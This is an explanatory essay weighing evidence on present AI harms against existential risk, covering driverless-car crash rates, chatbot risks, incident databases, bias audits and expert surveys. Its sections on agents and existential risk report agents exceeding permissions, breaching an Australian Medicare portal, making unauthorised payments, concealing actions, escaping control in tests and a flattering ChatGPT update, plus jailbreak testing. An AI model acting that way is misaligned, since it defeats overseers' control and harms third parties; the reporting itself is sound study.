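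The result depends heavily on which crashes count. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, but most of the crashes they discarded were very minor. Their judgement was subjective, though they kept the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate.

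Some of the difference may come from the roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers could not correct for this with the available mileage data. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But insurance data, which do not depend on police reports, also favor Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than insurers would have expected from human drivers.

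These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than the average driver where they operated, but they don't apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked the mileage. The average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

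Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision. In October 2025 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that Waymo's cars have blocked emergency vehicles.

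### Why deaths are hard to compare

A lower rate of minor crashes does not prove a lower rate of deaths, and deaths are so rare that a direct comparison takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how long in 2016. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, and deaths happen independently, the probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

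P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

The fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance, a fleet with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have only a 5 percent chance of causing no deaths. That chance is e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile and *n* is the number of miles. It falls to 0.05 when *rn* is about 3, and dividing 3 by the human death rate gives about 275 million miles.

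The 50 million miles in the IIHS study were far too few to compare rates of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's distance would average 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have none about one time in three. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes in those years is therefore weak evidence that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

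Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million each week, according to company figures reported by EVwire, a trade newsletter. At that rate it would have passed 275 million that summer. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. If that death counts, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Excluding it because the Waymo was not to blame would be fair only if the human figure also excluded deaths for which the driver was not to blame.

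The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same while it accumulates miles. Waymo keeps updating its software and entering new cities, so the early miles may be poor evidence of how safe the present cars are. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated after fewer miles. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark.

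### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. The evidence about harm to vulnerable users comes from company data, lawsuits and a few controlled studies, and each bears on a different question.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, since about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. The estimates do not cover what happened to these people afterwards or whether the conversations helped them.

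Chat logs from lawsuits can show that a chatbot failed badly in one case, but not how often it fails or what the person would have done otherwise. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In an earlier case, against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused that death.

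OpenAI has acknowledged two faults that could put vulnerable users at risk. In August 2025 it said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. Earlier that year it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so these ratings are a poor measure of whether an answer helps, especially when the user has delusions.

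Controlled studies can separate cause from coincidence, but they rarely include the people at greatest risk. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use different versions of ChatGPT, such as text or voice, for different kinds of conversation over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Comparisons between versions gave mixed results.

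A chatbot designed to treat mental health problems may help. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with mental health problems either used it for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average for those who used Therabot, much more than for those who waited. The comparison with a waiting list may overstate the benefit, since contact with almost any helper might do some good. Therabot was also built for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations, so the trial does not show that a general chatbot is safe for someone in crisis. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots help more of their vulnerable users than they harm.

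### Agents with too much access

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the cases occurred between January and 6 October, mostly in May or June. OpenAI generally discovered or disclosed them months later.

In a case that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused it access. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted before it went ahead. Such reasoning is of little use as a safeguard if nobody reads it until months later, and OpenAI did not discover the payment, made on 26 June, until September.

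Training may have encouraged such behaviour. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. Yoshua Bengio argued in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. If so, the objective was again a poor proxy, because it could reward correct answers that the agent had broken the rules to get.

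The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models tried to obtain non-public data from a health statistics agency. When that failed, it breached the portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records or personal information.

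OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, first read the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. The four-week delay in reporting the breach was a separate failure that better monitoring would not have prevented.

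OpenAI says it has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security controls and improved its grading. It also says it now monitors all such runs for misbehaviour. Blocking internet access removes the excess permission, because an agent that cannot reach outside websites cannot break into them. But this remedy is harder to apply to deployed agents, because customers want them to browse, send emails and buy things. Those agents need narrower limits, such as a list of permitted websites or a spending cap.

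The 19 cases do not show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, which suggests that incidents this serious are rare, but the total depends on what the company looked for and chose to publish. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research group Transluce found further unwanted activity involving several federal agencies and five states, though the group could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, involving various models, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

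### Where safety has improved

Driverless taxis and sepsis prediction have the clearest evidence of improvement. In both, outsiders could measure the rate of failures, such as failures per mile driven or per patient seen. Without a rate, a rise in incidents may mean only that more people are using a system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the raw number of self-driving incidents rose very slightly while the number per mile fell, although both trends were small enough to be due to chance.

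American companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021, so they cannot publish only favorable results. Epic did not have to report its sepsis model's failures, but hospitals had records of every patient, including those the model missed, and researchers could use these records to check the model's accuracy. Hospitals could then replace the model or change its alert threshold.

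Regulators can also take driverless cars off the road. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to federal investigators, so someone also needs to check the reports that companies are required to file.

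It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these arrangements. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. IIHS wants the government to require every operator to report its mileage, partly because IIHS researchers had to read hundreds of crash reports by hand and could not keep doing so as fleets grow.

Chatbots and agents have weaker arrangements for reporting and responding to accidents. OpenAI publishes how many users it has but not what happens to those in distress. It can withdraw a model within days, as it did with the flattering version of ChatGPT, but it made that decision itself. The company says in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by agents.

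## How good the evidence is for each concern

Many people who prioritize present harms say the evidence for those harms is better than the evidence for existential risk. This is plainly true for driverless taxis, because researchers can count crashes per mile. It is much less clear for chatbots, which have no comparable rate. "Evidence" also covers very different things, from a crash rate to an argument about machines that do not exist yet.

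### What each kind of evidence can show

In a controlled test, researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, for example by sending a model two résumés that differ only in the name. This can show what causes an effect, but the conditions may be unlike real use. In an audit of a live system, the auditor studies decisions about real people, but needs access to the records, which may be misleading. For example, ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores only with new charges, not with crimes committed.

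A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, so it shows how common a harm is. Courts and inquiries can demand documents and establish who knew what, as Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt did. But they examine few cases, and a settlement often leaves the facts undecided. An incident report shows that something happened at least once, or that somebody alleged it.

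Forecasts and arguments from mechanism can concern harms that have never occurred. People can score a forecast once its date arrives, but until then they have to judge it by the forecaster's reasoning and track record. An argument from mechanism explains how a harm could happen, but on its own it rarely shows how often the harm occurs. It may be as strong as a proof, like the formula behind the COMPAS dispute, or depend on untested assumptions.

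The table gives examples of each kind.

| | Bias | Accountability | Security | Safety | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | Paired résumés | Test calls to New York's complaints line | Poisoned training data | Radiologists given wrong advice | Tests of whether agents can do AI research |
| Audits of live systems | Hospital software, COMPAS | Searches for the bias audits New York requires | Flaws found in Gemini and Copilot | Epic's sepsis model | Outside reviews, of present models only |
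| Rates | Wrong flags among people who did not reoffend | None for how often victims get redress | Success rates in contests, not in real use | Crashes per mile | None |
| Courts and inquiries | Dutch fine over nationality data | Robodebt, Air Canada | Few | Uber crash investigation | None |
| Incident reports | Arrest after a false face match | Late notice of the Medicare breach | Altered version of Cline | OpenAI's 19 cases | Agents escaping control in tests |
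| Forecasts | Little used | Little used | Expected limits on resistance to attack | Little used | Dates for advanced AI, chances of extinction |
| Arguments from mechanism | Labels that record past decisions | Many hands | One channel for instructions and data | Poor proxies, misplaced trust | Instrumental convergence |

The claim that these concerns have better evidence holds best for bias and safety, where auditors have measured particular products. Even for bias, though, nobody has a total for the people whom AI systems have wrongly refused a job or a benefit. On accountability, inquiries have explained a few failures in great detail, but nobody knows what share of the people harmed by AI systems get redress. On security, researchers have shown many times that attacks work, but few attacks on users have been confirmed, so most of the evidence is about what could happen. Overall, the evidence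 is good enough to show that particular people were wronged, but not how large present harms are altogether, which anyone who calls them the bigger problem would need to know.

### Two incident databases

Articles about the harm AI is already doing often cite the number of recorded incidents, which usually comes from one of two databases. One is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020. Anyone can submit an incident, and its *About* page encourages submitting doubtful cases too. Human editors review the submissions and merge news stories about the same event into one numbered incident. The founders modeled the database on those used in aviation safety. However, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that news stories are a poor source for learning why a system failed.

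The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find cases. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and everything else.

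*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. In mid-September, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly eleven times as many. Hazards explain only part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's software found 435 in January 2026 alone, not counting hazards.

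One reason is that the software covers news in many languages, while the AI Incident Database depends on its editors' time and leans towards English-language media. The software also lets in cases that a careful editor might reject. The OECD entries for three days in September 2026 include Iowa's plan for spending the money from a legal settlement with Meta, which is classed as an incident. Two other entries, both classed as hazards, seem to describe the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The software is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a new event, so a long-running story can be counted several times.

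One person's choices greatly affect the smaller database, the AI Incident Database. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

An incident count can rise while AI becomes safer. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in a million does harm, and journalists report a tenth of those cases. A database of press-reported incidents gains 10 entries. The next year people have 300 million conversations, the rate of harm halves, and journalists report a fifth of the cases. Now 150 conversations do harm and the database gains 30 entries.

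*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Atherton attributes part of the recent rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. His own searches also affect the count. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo, which he found by searching back through local news after reading about fake videos around an election there. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Editors also keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years change.

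The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because news coverage can grow much faster than the use of AI. Calculating that rate requires a count of uses, which nobody has for most kinds of AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that there is no register of generative AI use and no agreed unit of exposure to deepfakes. More reports of deepfakes could therefore mean more harm, better detection or more coverage.

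The AI Incident Database can be checked against California's records on self-driving cars, because the state requires companies to report on them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes an attempt to use the database alone to work out which of six phases self-driving car incidents had reached. The results agreed with California's records little better than chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data noticed changes that the statistical method missed, so the database has some use for spotting trends, but a trend read from the totals alone may well be wrong.

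The total also counts every entry equally, though the entries differ enormously in importance. Incident 1492 is the strike on the school in Minab, and Incident 1493 is a mistake two chatbots made about a graveyard photograph connected with the strike.

### Deepfakes and fraud

Most of the incidents recorded for 2025 do not fit neatly into any of the four concerns. TechRound summarises an analysis by the news site Cybernews, which counted 346 incidents that year. Deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) were involved in 179, fraud in 132 and both in 107, so 204 incidents (59 percent) involved at least one of the two. In one case, a Florida couple lost $45,000 to criminals posing as Elon Musk.

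These are mostly cases of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a working AI system to harm others. They do not fit well under safety, because the software did what its user wanted, under security, because nobody attacked the software, or under bias, because it did not treat one group worse than another. Accountability is the closest fit, because victims often cannot find out whose tool the criminals used. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies about half of all incidents in the database as intentional. The totals are therefore good evidence that people are using AI to do harm now, but much weaker evidence for putting bias, accountability, security and safety first.

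Bias is particularly easy for journalists to miss. According to Booth, reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. This does not show that discrimination itself fell. A woman who sends $15,000 to a scammer using a copy of her daughter's voice will probably learn what happened, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system usually won't, so journalists have little to report until somebody audits the system.

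### Expected risks and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025 with the risks that developers and researchers write about. For developers, the study used 37,401 mentions of risks in the notes that accompany models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. For researchers, it used 967 risks from a collection of 43 academic and industry frameworks.

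Bias made up over 44 percent of the risks developers mentioned but 27 percent of recorded harms. Malicious use made up 4 percent of the risks developers mentioned and 17 percent of the risks researchers mentioned, but over 22 percent of recorded harms. Researchers wrote more about slow changes to society, and economic and environmental harms made up 18 percent of the risks they mentioned but only 4 percent of recorded harms.

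These figures do not show that developers worry too much about bias. They are shares of a total, so a wave of deepfake scams reduces the share for bias even if bias stays the same. The category is also broad, since about 12 of the 44 percentage points concern toxic content rather than unequal treatment. Developers also copy much of this text from one another. Of the notes with a risk section, 96 percent had one identical to another model's, and the comparison counted the copies, so the 44 percent may partly reflect which standard warning developers happened to copy.

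Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security made up 1 percent of the harms recorded from news reports, compared with 6 percent of the risks researchers listed. The low share of harms is consistent with the shortage of confirmed attacks, though companies have reasons not to disclose them.

AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1 percent of both developers' mentions and recorded harms. Atherton drew a similar lesson from the incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026, writing that the dominant threat was cheap, believable fakes rather than "superintelligence". Both findings describe incidents already in the database. They are weak evidence about future risk, because the argument for existential risk concerns systems that plan and act far better than those of 2024. The low share is evidence against the claim that AI systems were already doing widespread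 harm by pursuing their own goals, but the case for existential risk does not require that claim. Shares of incidents are also a poor guide to rare disasters, since a disaster that killed a million people might be recorded as a single incident.

### When the audit affects the result

Controlled tests of bias avoid the problems of news reports, but their results can depend on how the tester asks the question. An earlier study of charitable aid found that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put names that signal race and gender on invented applications and sent 40,726 requests to five current models. Depending on the request, the model rated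 an applicant from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. With that many, about two would look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction, and none remained significant. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher than white applicants, which is roughly half the advantage in the earlier study and was not significant after the correction.

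The order in which candidates were listed mattered about as much as their names. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places in the ranking (0.094 standard deviations), while the largest effect of race on the ranking was 0.049 standard deviations. The paper's title overstates this result, because the two effects could be equal given the uncertainty. Still, a tester who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake an order effect for racial bias.

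Tests that were too obvious gave no information about racial bias. Models always declared a tie when they ranked the same application under four names, one for each race. They also did so when all the names came from one group and the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked what the request was for, models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications that also varied in quality.

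The researchers also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed biased against Black applicants, but the two groups' applications were different. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the apparent gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.01.

The study does not show that language models are unbiased. It used only 12 basic profiles in each field, could not rule out small effects, and did not test any system that employers use. But it is a good reason to be cautious about small gaps in other laboratory tests, including those that seem to show newer models favouring women or Black applicants. Larger gaps are more reliable evidence. For example, details of a test's wording could not plausibly explain the gap in face analysis that Buolamwini and Gebru found between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

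### Evidence about extinction

Nobody can observe extinction in advance, so researchers look for evidence of steps that might lead to it. They can test whether agents exceed their permissions, hide what they have done or speed up AI research. Some of this evidence also supports the concern about safety. For example, the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal caused an accident and showed that an agent will sometimes break into a system to finish its task.

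The later steps, from misbehaving agents to extinction, have much less support. No public evidence shows an AI system surviving a determined attempt to shut it down, let alone overpowering a country. The case for these steps rests on arguments about mechanisms, such as instrumental convergence, and on forecasts. Some forecasts can be checked, and the AI Futures Project has graded its predictions for 2025. But no result in the meantime can show that a 1 percent estimate of the chance of extinction was right and a 10 percent estimate was wrong.

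Indirect evidence can be strong. Engineers can judge whether a dam will hold by testing the concrete, surveying the ground and calculating the water pressure, because they have a well-tested theory of how structures fail and can check it against dams that have failed. Nobody has a comparable theory of how machines more capable than people would behave, or any past cases to check it against. The evidence for existential risk is therefore weaker than the evidence for present harms, as well as different in kind. This makes any precise estimate of the risk doubtful, including one close to zero.

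## Whether the four concerns are more tractable than existential risk

Many people who put present harms first also say these harms are easier to reduce. Their argument has four premises. Auditors can measure the harm and tell whether it is shrinking. Similar failures keep happening, so people can try different remedies and compare the results. Engineers and lawyers already know remedies that work. Existing law can compel somebody to apply them. Existential risk supposedly lacks these advantages, because nobody can measure the chance of extinction, extinction cannot happen twice, nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than people, and no law makes anyone prevent such a disaster.

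### Three meanings of "tractable"

Suppose the invented city's developers discover that giving less weight to some old files would stop their model from wrongly flagging so many foreign-born claimants. The problem is then technically tractable, but it is not institutionally tractable if the head of the welfare office rejects the fix because inspectors would find fewer irregular claims.

A charity with $50,000 to spend needs to know how much of the problem its money would solve, which is the problem's marginal tractability. If the head of the office has refused the fix, paying another engineer achieves nothing, but paying a lawyer might achieve a lot. If the city has already agreed to the fix, the money also achieves nothing, because the improvement will happen anyway. Anyone choosing where to help needs to consider marginal tractability, but the four premises mostly concern the technical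 and institutional kinds.

### The formula for choosing between problems

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good, has a formula for such choices. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 for a project that advised donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in 2014:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

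Scale is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in those resources that one extra dollar provides, so it is high when little money is already spent on the problem.

The table applies the formula to a donor with $10 million, using hypothetical figures. The scale of extinction is based on a probability of 0.1 percent and includes only the 8 billion people now alive.

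| | Unsafe medical software | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided by solving the whole problem | 10,000 | 8 million |
| Share solved by 1 percent more resources | 0.2 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Present spending | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.2 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Deaths avoided on average | 20 | 400 |

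In this example, harm from medical software is 200 times as tractable as extinction risk, yet the donor saves 20 times as many lives on average by funding work to reduce extinction risk. Present harms could therefore be much more tractable than existential risk and still not deserve priority.

The formula is a poor guide to the choice, however. Nobody knows the tractability of extinction risk to within a factor of a hundred, and if it were a hundredth of the figure in the table, the same $10 million would save only four lives on average. The blog post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* says that very few people try to solve the equation. The formula also works badly where effort produces results only above some minimum. For example, half the money needed for a lawsuit may achieve nothing, however neglected the problem is.

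### Measuring harm and comparing remedies

The first premise, that auditors can measure the harm, holds for bias and much of safety. It is weaker for security, because nobody knows how often attackers harm real users, and for accountability, because reformers cannot tell whether a new law has raised the share of victims who get redress.

Some people think the contrast with existential risk is overstated. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would make people state their assumptions, and a regulator could compare the estimated losses with the cost of precautions. But an insurer who lowers the price after a company adds a safeguard would be relying on a model of that safeguard,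 because nobody has seen it prevent a disaster. Insurers can at least check their models of terrorism against past attacks.

The second premise, that repeated failures let people compare remedies, also holds for bias and safety. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same patients with different labels, and Wong and colleagues compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model at the same four health systems. Security failures recur too, but attackers adapt to each remedy, so a defence that worked last year may fail this year. Large failures of accountability are harder to compare. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved different laws, agencies and courts, and researchers cannot rerun either to test whether a stronger ombudsman would have changed the outcome.

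Smaller failures that might lead to extinction can recur, even though extinction itself cannot. Agents escaped their developers' control several times in 2026, and developers can test whether a new restriction prevents further escapes. But a restriction that works on today's agents may not work on much more capable ones.

### Known remedies and the institutions that apply them

Of the four concerns, bias is the one people best know how to fix. Newer software with a fair threshold would remove much of the problem in the British police database, and changing the label in the hospital software removed most of its bias. The COMPAS dispute has no comparable fix. On safety, hospitals can test a product on their own patients before relying on it, but nobody has shown how to make a general chatbot reliably safe for a user with delusions. On security, companies can fix particular flaws and limit what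 an agent may do, but there is no general fix for prompt injection. On accountability, the remedies are rules such as liability without proof of carelessness, which are easy to write but hard to pass and enforce.

Institutions often delay or reject existing remedies. British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold to reduce bias, then lowered it again the next month. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems. Many healthcare organisations kept Epic's old sepsis model although a better version was available. Cline's makers failed to revoke a credential properly after a researcher warned them.

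Some organisations have acted promptly. Google and Microsoft repaired the flaws that researchers found in their assistants, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in the same month as the crash. The software companies could repair their products without giving up anything they wanted, and California did not need Cruise's agreement. The police chiefs, by contrast, would have lost leads by keeping the fairer setting, and no outside body made them keep it. Legal power helps when somebody is willing to use it, but how much an organisation must give up to apply a fix seems to matter at least as much.

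If that is right, past successes make the remaining problems look easier than they are, because organisations tend to make the easiest repairs first. The results of extra effort also vary widely within a single concern, such as bias. After one small audit, Microsoft's face analysis software made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, while Amsterdam worked for years on a fair welfare model and then shelved it. Nobody has calculated an average return on effort for bias or for the four concerns together.

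The fourth premise also understates how far the law covers extreme risks. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of human control. It is unclear whether regulators can enforce this requirement against a company that thinks its model is safe, but the same doubt applies to many laws on present harms.

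### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) allows a rough comparison of how much experts expect precautions to help with different risks. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

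The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it included disasters far smaller than extinction.

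The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not specify these efforts, because they feared that figures such as a percentage of national income would distort the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

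Mitigation lowered the mean severity of all 24 risks by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. One might expect a wider range if experts thought that familiar harms were far easier to reduce than extreme ones.

The probability of catastrophic harm fell most for some of the most extreme risks. The table shows the four largest falls, with concentration of power for comparison.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
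|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent | 10 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent | 9 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17 percent | 9 percent | 8 |
| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent | 7 |

The larger falls for the extreme risks do not establish that those risks are more tractable. Saeri and colleagues warn that the falls may be larger partly because the risks started higher and had further to fall. If mitigation removed 40 percent of every risk, a risk of 20 percent would fall by 8 percentage points and a risk of 10 percent by 4, even though mitigation worked equally well on both. The experts may also have believed that work on the extreme risks was already under way, or that those risks were easier to reduce. The study's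 design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Room to fall may not be the whole explanation. Competition started lower than the concentration of power but fell by a larger proportion, more than half compared with about two fifths. But different groups of experts rated the two risks, and each starting figure is uncertain by several points either way, so this difference could be due to chance.

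Of the 24 risks, unfair discrimination corresponds closely to bias, security vulnerabilities in AI systems to security, and unreliable systems to safety. According to the study's supplement, 100 experts claimed expertise in discrimination, 103 in security vulnerabilities and 127 in unreliable systems. With mitigation, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was between 5 and 10 percent for each of the three, since no risk fell below 5 percent and only five other risks stayed above 10 percent.

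Some experts explained why they expected mitigation to have limited effect. One gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of causing substantial harm and a 30 percent chance of causing severe harm under business as usual. With measures such as bias audits and human oversight, the expert lowered these figures only to 60 and 20 percent, because organisations might apply the measures unevenly or evade them under competitive pressure. On security, one expert thought that better isolation of systems and practised responses to incidents would make the worst attacks less likely, but that substantial incidents would remain common as more people used AI. Another blamed the design flaw that makes prompt injection possible, which can be mitigated only by error-prone safeguards outside the model.

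These figures are little help in judging marginal tractability, such as how much an extra million dollars would achieve, because the experts did not estimate what each measure would cost. Saeri and colleagues write that their study "leaves this tractability untouched". The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents some comments as expert views on tractability, but they are opinions about why a danger would last. One calls the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

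The panel may also have overstated the dangers. It consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. If the panel's starting probabilities were too high, the decreases from them were probably too large.

### Work on existential risk in 2026

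Some of the work on catastrophic risk has produced measurable progress. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first report on trends in advanced AI, which the UK government summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. They took minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. But they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and a few hours of expert work would not deter a group serious about building a weapon.

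Organisations also paused risky work after things went wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

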